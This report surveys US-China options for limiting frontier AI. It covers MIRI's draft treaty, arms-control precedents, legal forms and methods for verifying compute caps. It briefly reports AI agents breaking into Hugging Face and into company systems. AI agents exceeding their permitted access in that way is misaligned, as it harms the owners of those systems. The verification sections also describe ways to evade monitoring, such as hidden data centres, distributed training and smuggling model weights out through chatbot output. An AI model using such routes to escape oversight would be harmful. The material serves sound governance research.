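Trump's remarks about working with China vary. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". On 29 September, days after agreeing to the dialogue, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. In Shenzhen he described the technology as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. In Washington on 20 November he said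 both that "whoever wins SI wins" and that the two countries could work together on safeguards.

These statements are consistent if Trump accepts warnings about accidents and precautions against terrorists but rejects any limit on what American companies build. Bessent holds roughly the same position. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen he argued that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

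On that view, slowing down would be dangerous, so the US looks very unlikely to offer to limit training before January 2029. Bessent's argument is reasonable for Chinese cyberattacks but weaker for loss of control, because the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

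## What could a US-China agreement on limits contain?

A later administration might want more from China than a dialogue. Possible terms range from a phone call after an accident to a halt to superintelligence development. The terms that would slow developers most are generally also the ones a government would be most tempted to break.

### Six terms, from mildest to strictest

The mildest option is an incident channel, which the two governments have agreed to set up, though they haven't said when they would use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that they would likely use it if an agent broke into websites in either country. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The channel would help keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But each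 would give up some secrecy, since a useful warning reveals what a model can do and how it got out, so a government might keep quiet about a break-in that the victim hasn't noticed. It might also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

Under shared testing standards, laboratories in both countries would run the same tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, so that officials in each country could interpret the other's results. Both sides would have to share sensitive knowledge, because a good test of hacking skill reveals attacks that work. A developer could cheat by training its model to pass, or by testing one version and releasing another. If the two countries also agreed not to publish the weights of any model that fails, China would give up more than the United States, because its leading companies rely on open releases.

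Bans on particular uses would build on the existing understanding about nuclear weapons. The two countries could, for example, promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven attacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. This would make civilians safer without restricting developers. But each military would lose an option it may want in a war over Taiwan, and neither could check the other's compliance by examining its software. Fear of retaliation would probably do more than any inspection to make the two countries keep the promise.

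An agreement could restrict developers directly by banning recursive self-improvement without human control. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. China would benefit because American laboratories could not suddenly pull ahead by putting AI in charge of their research. The United States would be safer from a loss of control over a Chinese or American model, but its companies would give up more because they are probably closer to automating research. Cheating would be easy to hide, because it would happen inside a data centre and a company could employ somebody to approve whatever the AI proposes.

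A cap on training compute is easier to check, but the two sides would argue about where to set it. A cap of 10^27 operations would hardly affect Chinese developers for now, because DeepSeek used about a hundredth of that for its V4 model. A cap of 10^25 would restrict both countries but might favour China, whose developers are used to working with less compute. Each side could cheat by using undeclared chips, or by splitting one large run into several that look unrelated.

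A halt to superintelligence development would require the largest concessions from both sides. The United States would give up its lead, and China would give up its hope of overtaking. In return, each would know that the other could not use superintelligence to dominate it, and that nobody would lose control of one. China might refuse because a halt would keep it in second place. The agreement would also have to specify who decides when the halt ends. A veto for each country would let either one hold the other back indefinitely, but without vetoes the halt might last only until one of them lost patience.

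VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the current US-China relationship may not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit. He argues that China has little reason to stop because it is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up.

### When would both sides keep their word?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American laboratories that see a growing need to slow down but would be at a disadvantage if they did so alone. Governments have the same problem. Suppose the US and China can each either restrain their developers or let them race. The made-up scores below show how good each outcome is for each country, with the American score first.

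| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains its developers, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

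The fear of losing control can change the result. Let p be the probability that a race ends in a catastrophe that costs each side 20 points, whichever side causes it. Breaking the deal is then worth 4 − 20p, which is less than 3 if p is above 5%. With p at 10%, the scores become:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| US races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now neither side gains by breaking the deal first, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race loses less by racing too. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only for a government that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to keep its word.

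Catching cheats can make up for a lack of fear. Let q be the probability that the other side discovers the cheating early enough to resume its own programme, which leaves both in a race. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3q − 20p, and mutual restraint is stable if

3q + 20p > 1

Two governments that saw no risk of catastrophe would each need a better than one in three chance of catching the other cheating. If they put the risk at 2%, a one in five chance would be enough. If winning alone were worth 10 points instead of 4, governments that saw no risk would need an almost four in five chance.

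Leaders act on the level of risk they believe in. MIRI, the research institute whose draft agreement comes next, says that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Trump calls such fears a conspiracy, so his administration presumably puts the risk close to zero, and an agreement would have to rest on inspections alone.

Sharing information without agreeing on limits could make things worse. In a 2016 model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers may take more risks if they know how far along their rivals are.

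### MIRI's draft, article by article

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, says in its *Summary* (2026) that catastrophe is the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. In November 2025, four of its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a complete draft agreement with fifteen articles.

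Under Article I, every member promises not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the limits used in practice are numerical.

Article III puts an Executive Council in charge. Its initial members are the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. A technical body runs the system from day to day. Its director-general can change a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

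Article IV sets the limits on training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| Below 10^22 | No restriction |

Developers could use no more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. These limits are very low. Using 10^24 operations costs about $840,000 at $3 an hour per chip and the chip speed that MIRI assumes. The 10^24 threshold is a hundredth of California's. By MIRI's count, 50 to 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, and people could keep using them.

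Article V gives members 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. MIRI chose that number because such a group would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. MIRI thinks governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, but admits that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

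Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chip-making machines would need approval from both Washington and Beijing. Under Article VII, inspectors would check what the chips are doing, and members would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check.

Article VIII restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. It also forbids members to fund, publish or teach research that the technical body has prohibited. MIRI argues that without these restrictions, better methods would eventually make home computers dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. In the United States this article would raise First Amendment problems, and the Supreme Court made clear in 1957 that a treaty can't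 override constitutional rights.

Under Article IX, each country sets up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish forbidden work. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of whom are critical.

Article X protects whistleblowers and allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it.

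Article XI gives a country accused of cheating five days to explain itself. Article XII allows members to use sabotage or force as a last resort. Under Article XIII, the technical body tests permitted models to see whether the thresholds are still low enough. Under Article XIV, only the council's members can amend the agreement, though other countries can make recommendations.

Under Article XV, a country can leave after 12 months' notice. It must first hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, and other countries could still use force against it after it leaves. In practice, leaving would mean giving up advanced AI, as the agreement is designed to ensure, but no American president has ever accepted such an exit clause.

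MIRI concedes that its plan would give up the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and lacks political support. The halt could last for decades. The draft takes the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as its starting point. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also objects that the book argues at length that superintelligence would be disastrous, but much less fully that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments need one now.

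### Smaller first steps

MIRI also describes how governments might work up to its agreement. They would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Next, each would give the other a confidential annual report on its most important AI systems and data centres, and notice of major training runs. Limits would come only after that. Godek and Elmgren's more modest proposal, for regular talks modelled on the naval safety meetings, includes no limits.

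The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks for less than MIRI does but has much more support inside the industry. It calls on the US government to support joint work between countries on the technology and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies had endorsed it. By one count, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, together about 4% of the staff LinkedIn listed for the three companies.

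The open letter from frontier lab employees doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this approach was right, because people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree to prepare. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter plays down the danger.

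The letter doesn't specify a threshold, a deadline or an institution. Someone could sign it and later oppose every actual cap, so it is good evidence that AI researchers are worried but weak evidence that they support any particular limit. Its request is also the easiest to grant, because a president could fund research on how to verify limits long before the two countries agreed on any. Both a cap and MIRI's full halt would need that research.

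### What made earlier arms treaties possible?

MIRI's draft borrows from nuclear treaties throughout. It acknowledges that these precedents show only that governments can agree on such clauses, which might still fail for AI.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, and later to one. Both governments had come to see missile defence as a poor investment, because the other side could overwhelm it by adding warheads, which cost less. Their arsenals were also roughly equal by then, and satellites could detect the large radars that a defence needed.

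The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 of them and the United States about 850. NATO had recently placed missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets within minutes, which gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons and accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. A complete ban is also easier to check than a numerical limit, since finding a single missile proves a violation.

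New START, signed in 2010, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. By then, the two countries had been inspecting each other's missile bases for two decades, and both had more warheads than they needed. President Obama promised to spend about $85 billion on the nuclear weapons complex, which helped him win 71 Senate votes for ratification. The treaty expired in February 2026.

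The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspections. Moscow opposed them, and Washington accepted a treaty without them because it had already given up biological weapons on its own and thought they had little military use. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built up a huge biological weapons programme. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

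AI has some features of both cases. Satellites can detect a large data centre about as easily as a missile base, and inspectors can count chips. Research on algorithms is more like biological research, since a small team can do it in an ordinary building and most of it has peaceful uses. A cap on compute could therefore have inspections like those of the INF Treaty, while a ban on algorithm research might be as poorly enforced as the Biological Weapons Convention.

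The political conditions are worse for AI than they were for missile defence in 1972, when neither superpower expected to gain much from it. Both governments now expect to gain a great deal from AI, and the United States would be giving up a lead. Private companies build the models and earn tens of billions of dollars from them, so a limit would have powerful opponents at home. The technology could also change faster than negotiators can agree. The first START treaty took nine years of intermittent talks, and in the nine years to 2026 AI went from the first transformers, the design behind today's language models, to agents that break into companies' computer systems. An accident that hurt people in both countries might make both governments see less to gain from racing, but negotiators can't plan on one.

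### Which legal form?

An American president can make an agreement in four ways.

| Form | Who must approve it | Can it change domestic law? | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Sometimes directly, but usually Congress must pass a statute | By giving the notice that the treaty requires |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both chambers | Yes, through the statute that approves it | Usually by giving notice, but the statute stays in force |
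| Sole executive agreement | Nobody but the president | Very little, and it can't override a statute | By giving any notice it requires |
| Political commitment | Nobody but the president | No | At any time, without breaking international law |

With all 100 senators present, a treaty needs 67 votes. A congressional-executive agreement usually needs 60 Senate votes to end debate and a majority in the House. Congress used this form for arms control in 1972, when it approved an agreement to freeze the number of missile launchers. A 1961 statute bars the president from agreeing to a militarily significant limit on American armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. If a cap covered models the Pentagon uses, opponents could argue that this law applies.

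A president acting alone could make promises about what the executive branch already controls, such as incident warnings or decisions on chip exports. But no existing law clearly lets a president forbid a training run, so a cap on private companies would need a statute whatever form the agreement took. For example, after the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Congress still had to pass an act in 1998 to apply it to American companies.

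Presidents have repeatedly left treaties without asking Congress. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and Trump from the INF Treaty in 2019. When senators challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who was right. Political commitments are weaker still. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, and Trump left it less than three years after Obama concluded it.

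Congress could make it harder for a president to leave the agreement. In 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the senators present. It could copy that clause for an AI agreement, though no court has tested it. Writing the cap into domestic law would be more reliable, because American companies would still have to obey it after a president had left the agreement. But Chinese companies could then exceed the limits while American ones could not. To solve this, the law could suspend the cap if the president certifies, with evidence, that China has broken the deal. A president who disliked the cap might abuse that clause, so Congress should give itself a quick vote to overturn the certification.

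### Bringing in other countries

The United States and China could start without other countries, as Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested when he signed "Pacing the Frontier". MIRI estimates that the next closest developer would then need a couple of years to catch up with the frontier. The two governments would have to use that time to bring in other countries with chip factories, large data centres or strong laboratories.

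The chip-makers matter most because Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could each obstruct new supplies of advanced chips, but could also undermine the agreement by selling to countries outside it. Taiwan is the most difficult case because Beijing regards it as Chinese territory and would not accept it as a separate member. MIRI points to a solution from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. It could similarly follow the principles of an AI agreement and admit inspectors to its chip factories without becoming a member.

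Countries with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, depend on imported chips, so the United States could supply them only if they joined the agreement. This condition would be less effective at limiting their use of chips they already own. France has its own frontier developer, Mistral, and might object to an agreement that the United States and China can amend without consulting it. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the United States could restrict it through Google, its American parent.

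MIRI's proposed agreement would attract members by letting them buy chips and run permitted models under inspection, while countries outside it would normally get no new chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers peaceful nuclear technology and has 191 parties. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has lived with those exceptions, but a halt to superintelligence would fail if a single country outside the agreement built it. A cap meant to slow the race could still work with a few small countries outside, as long as they couldn't buy enough chips to catch up.

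## How could each side check that the other complies?

Large training runs leave traces that an inspector can look for. A run of 10^26 operations uses 100,000 H100s for about a month, or 10,000 for most of a year. Those chips come from fewer than 20 factories, and running them takes as much electricity as a town does.

Most proposals rely on what Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call compute accounting. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and can confirm what most of them were doing, the unexplained chip time limits how large a secret training run could be. The accounting has to be very accurate. If a country declares a million chips and inspectors can vouch for 99% of their working hours, the other 1% is equivalent to 10,000 chips running all year, which is enough for 10^26 operations.

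According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must check both that declared data centres do what their owners claim and that there are no undeclared ones. The paper describes six layers of checks: security features in the chips, recorders on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and spying. Once fully developed, each layer should be able to catch a violation by itself. For now, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the first three, which are technical.

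Scher and Thiergart made rough estimates in 2024 of how long various methods would take to get ready, assuming strong political support:

| Method | What it can show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it is | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Whether the register is right | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Under 1 year |
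| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train one model together | Under 1 year |
| Power readings, compared with those of approved work | That chips have switched to other work | Under 2 years |
| Re-running part of a declared job | Whether the job happened as declared | 1 to 5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitors next to the chips | What each chip computes | 2 to 5 years |

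Researchers have since tested parts of the slower methods, but nobody appears to have proved them at the scale of a large data centre.

### Counting the chips

A register lists every AI chip by serial number, owner and location. New chips are easy to register because officials can record them at the factory and follow them through packaging and delivery. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) think this would work with today's concentrated supply chain. If it didn't, governments could stop production at the few factories involved.

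Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use this count, think more research could trace much of the rest, but around a million would still have no known owner. A government could also claim that working chips had been scrapped, so inspectors would need to see the remains.

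*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks on exported chips would let governments test methods that an AI agreement might later depend on. It rates live, auditor-directed video tours of data centres as relatively established and moderately expensive. Audits of the computing power cloud companies supply to each customer are newer.

### Heat and electricity

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a big one needs big cooling equipment. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need, and missed every site below. That many chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a building that small rarely has cooling towers. The cooling equipment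 for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

The 10 MW limit rests on one analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten admit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A government that wants to hide a site can conceal it better than the companies in Clymer's sample, which weren't trying to hide theirs.

Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because it draws almost the same power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137, and some factories. The utility holds these records, and in China the utility is usually state-owned. A site with its own gas turbines might not appear in them.

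### Inspectors on site

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as deployable now, but notes that they need many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and guarded gates can cover the time between visits, so that nobody can move chips and show them to inspectors again at a second site.

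There are few enough large data centres to make inspections manageable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, though that was probably an undercount.

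Inspectors who visit a site can confirm that the chips are there, but they can't tell by looking whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

### Chips that keep a record

The best-known answer comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which adapts an idea from nuclear inspections. It works in four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It also stores a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
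2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes and check for signs of tampering.
4. The developer supplies the record that matches each hash, and a secure facility re-runs short stretches of the training to see whether they produce those weights.

Inspectors can check the record of a training run by repeating a few parts of it, which should be enough to expose a false record. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. If the results match the record, the inspectors know how much compute the run used and what data went in.

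They don't have to examine every chip. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, each about three times as fast as an H100, and someone uses a few of them for a 30-day run of 10^25 operations. The run needs about 1,300 chips, a share x of roughly 0.00013. If inspectors examine n chips at random, their chance of picking at least one from the secret run is

p = 1 − (1 − x)^n

For a 90% chance, n is about 18,000 chips a month. Shavit allows for chips that happened not to save anything and arrives at 232,000 a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that takes about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

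Catching a run of 10^24 operations, the lower cap in MIRI's draft agreement, would take ten times as many inspectors. With 20 million chips of that speed, it would take about 4,600 inspectors.

A cheater would have to disable the record-keeping without leaving marks or fake a training record that produces the right weights, and both look difficult. Using chips that inspectors don't know about is easier. Many older chips also lack the security hardware the method needs, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. He presents the method as a list of problems to solve rather than a finished system.

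Re-running a calculation to check it depends on getting the same result twice, and small rounding differences can prevent that. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) notes that in April 2026 DeepSeek published software that makes its V4 model's calculations repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more ambitious device, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a sealed box. Opening the box would destroy the chip. The processor could report what the chip does, or stop it from working unless an international body renews the chip's licence. They thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. But a device that can switch off another country's computers could also be used as a weapon, so Baker and colleagues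 suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Recording what goes in and out

Cankaya and colleagues designed a recorder for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It hashes all the data that passes through and sends inspectors only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors later choose some hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

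This makes it hard, but not impossible, to take a secret model out of the building. An operator could hide pieces of the model in its chatbot's word choices. In the worst case, a centre with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. The recorder also can't prevent secret work inside the building. If a hidden model did AI research there, its best ideas might fit into a few pages of text.

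Cankaya and colleagues hadn't built the hardware when they published the design. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is trivial for a government. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper published by MIRI, proposes a whole system that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. It combines network recorders, re-running computations on several kinds of machine, physical monitoring, and wiping the chips' memory.

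### Watching the current

In the newest test, Kimpson (2026) used a much simpler instrument, a sensor clamped around a power cable of a single Nvidia H200 (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). He recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering requests, and fitted a program to flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training. It also detected all 188 cases in which he hid training between requests, typically within three seconds.

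Earlier tests instead taught a program to recognize training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reached 97% accuracy and Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98%, but that detection in Rahman and Tajdari's test fell to 43% for one disguise the program had not seen. A program that looks for departures from permitted work is harder to fool, because a cheater has to imitate one particular job.

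Kimpson's test used one chip and a tiny model, with 168 million weights, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the detector. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. The detector also depends on clean recordings of permitted work, which set its alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to 340 periods of these recordings, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would therefore have to see the code that runs while the sensor makes its first recordings.

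Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between them. The slow links can carry a chatbot's text but not the constant updates that ordinary large-scale training needs. Inspectors could confirm the wiring with visits and cameras, without reading any code. The limit might hinder permitted work with images and video, and it would fail if developers learned to train with much less communication.

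### People who know

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them first. Whether they succeed depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. An American engineer might get a reward for reporting a secret training run, while a Chinese engineer who reports one to foreigners might go to prison. An agreement could require both countries to protect whistleblowers, but inspectors would also have trouble checking whether they did.

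Spying doesn't need the other side's permission, but a government often can't show its evidence to others without exposing the source. Spying can also take a long time to uncover a violation. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme had been running for well over a decade when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it.

### A hidden site with 10,000 chips

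Suppose a government puts 10,000 chips into a building that it doesn't declare, and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and uses 1.4 kW including cooling. Then

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

10,000 × 1.4 kW = 14 MW

At the price MIRI gives for H100s in 2025, the chips would cost about $310 million, which is affordable for either government.

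Satellites would probably detect the site if it looked like an ordinary data centre, since it is above the 10 MW limit. They might well miss it inside a steelworks, where heat and heavy power lines are normal. Two sites with 5,000 chips each would both be below the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be difficult to hide.

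*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could secretly train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under water, but only under demanding conditions. The data center would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. A disused mine is more convenient for repairs, and the builders could pass off the work as mining.

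A chip register would reveal the site only if its chips were made after the agreement. If every chip made since then had a known address, 10,000 missing ones would stand out. But if the government had set aside older chips before the agreement, they would be about 1% of the roughly one million chips with no known owner.

Inspectors can install network recorders and current sensors only at sites they have access to, so the devices wouldn't help elsewhere. The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which proposes such a system, concedes this and calls the solutions "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped". A surprise inspection would confirm or dispel a suspicion, but inspectors would need to know where to go, and under MIRI's draft China and the United States could each veto the visit if it were the suspected country.

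That leaves people. Builders, electricians and researchers would all know something, and the run would give them 290 days to talk.

No single method is dependable, but combining independent methods makes detection more likely. If satellites, chip audits and informants each had a 20% chance of finding a secret site in time, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. That would deter a government that would keep its word if it faced a one in three chance of getting caught, but it might not deter one that expected to dominate the world by winning the AI race.

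The level of the cap matters at least as much as the quality of the detectors:

| Cap on operations | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach it | Time for 100 chips in a container |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10^26 | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 790 years |

Inspectors can ignore the containers if the cap is 10^26, but a single container could exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 within a year, and satellites would not detect it. A high cap becomes less useful as developers learn to get more from each operation, so governments would have to keep lowering it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the cap falls, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of the system to fail.

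### Training spread over many sites

Normally the chips in a training run exchange updates constantly, so developers put them close together. Newer methods train a separate copy of the model at each site and periodically average the copies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that this often cuts communication by a factor of up to 500, which may make ordinary internet connections fast enough. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest collaborative run of this kind so far, which produced a model with 72 billion weights.

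In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, estimated what it would cost to break a cap by using many small sites, each below the limit of 16 H100s at which MIRI's own draft requires registration. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 operations, about $31 million for 10^25, and about $3.8 billion for 10^26.

The cost rises steeply because many copies of the model drift apart during training, and because a small site can't hold a large model. The $3.8 billion run would produce a model only about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10^25 operations. Very small sites are therefore a serious threat to a low cap, but they are a poor way to get around a high one. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from much smaller experiments.

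Scher and Thiergart worry more about medium-sized sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have as much computing power as one giant data centre, but each would draw only about 6 MW, too little for satellites to detect it reliably. A government could afford to split a training run across them even if that made it cost 30% more. This is the main reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings. Rahman also recommends tracking chips, along with whistleblowers, financial investigations, and registration limits that count a site's memory as well as its speed.

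### Training disguised as ordinary use

A declared data centre may be the best place to cheat, because it already has the chips, the power and a legitimate reason to have both. An operator with a million chips could match the hidden site by diverting only 1% of the chips' time.

Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that officially takes 10^25 operations may actually take 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could overstate this repetition and use the extra time for something else, which would be hard to see in the accounts. Re-running part of the job on the same type of chip would show how much time it needs.

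Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to tell apart from ordinary use. The model spends most of its time producing answers, and the operator then uses the best ones to adjust its weights. Power readings for much of this work would look like those from normal business. Inspectors would do better to check whether the weights have changed, because answering questions doesn't change them.

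### Research that needs little compute

Counting chips would not reveal a researcher who has thought of a better training method, and a small team's equipment might not appear in any register. Scher and Thiergart put the number of people with the skills to work on frontier models or advanced chips at hundreds to thousands. Governments could track where those people work, and inspectors could interview them. A whole team that stopped publishing and moved to the same town would be suspicious. This monitoring is intrusive, though, and works badly for students who are not yet known in the field.

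A ban on recursive self-improvement is somewhat easier to check, because AI systems that do research need chips too. Inspectors could look for this research in the records of a declared data centre. They would still have to distinguish a model writing ordinary software from one designing its successor, and the requests to each may look much alike.

Inspectors can limit the benefits of a new method because it is most valuable in a large training run, which needs chips that inspectors may be able to find. This protection weakens as methods improve.

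### Military sites

The US and Chinese armed forces both use AI, and neither will want to give foreign inspectors access to it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that governments could check the use of data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI in weapons face severe political obstacles.

If military bases were exempt, they would be the obvious place for a secret run. Power wouldn't be a problem, since a single naval reactor produces tens of megawatts or more. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because doing so could make checking much harder.

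One compromise would allow each country a small number of uninspected chips. A thousand chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. Inspectors would count the chips going in at the gate, as they did with missiles at some factories during the Cold War, and wouldn't have to see what happens inside the site. The allowance would have to be much smaller if the cap were 10^24 operations, and military leaders would probably ask for a larger one.

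### Checking without stealing

A frontier model's weights fit on a few hard drives and may have cost billions of dollars to produce. Any inspector with access to the weights can steal them, and the country with the better models has more to lose. Even a list of chips and their locations would help an enemy choose targets.

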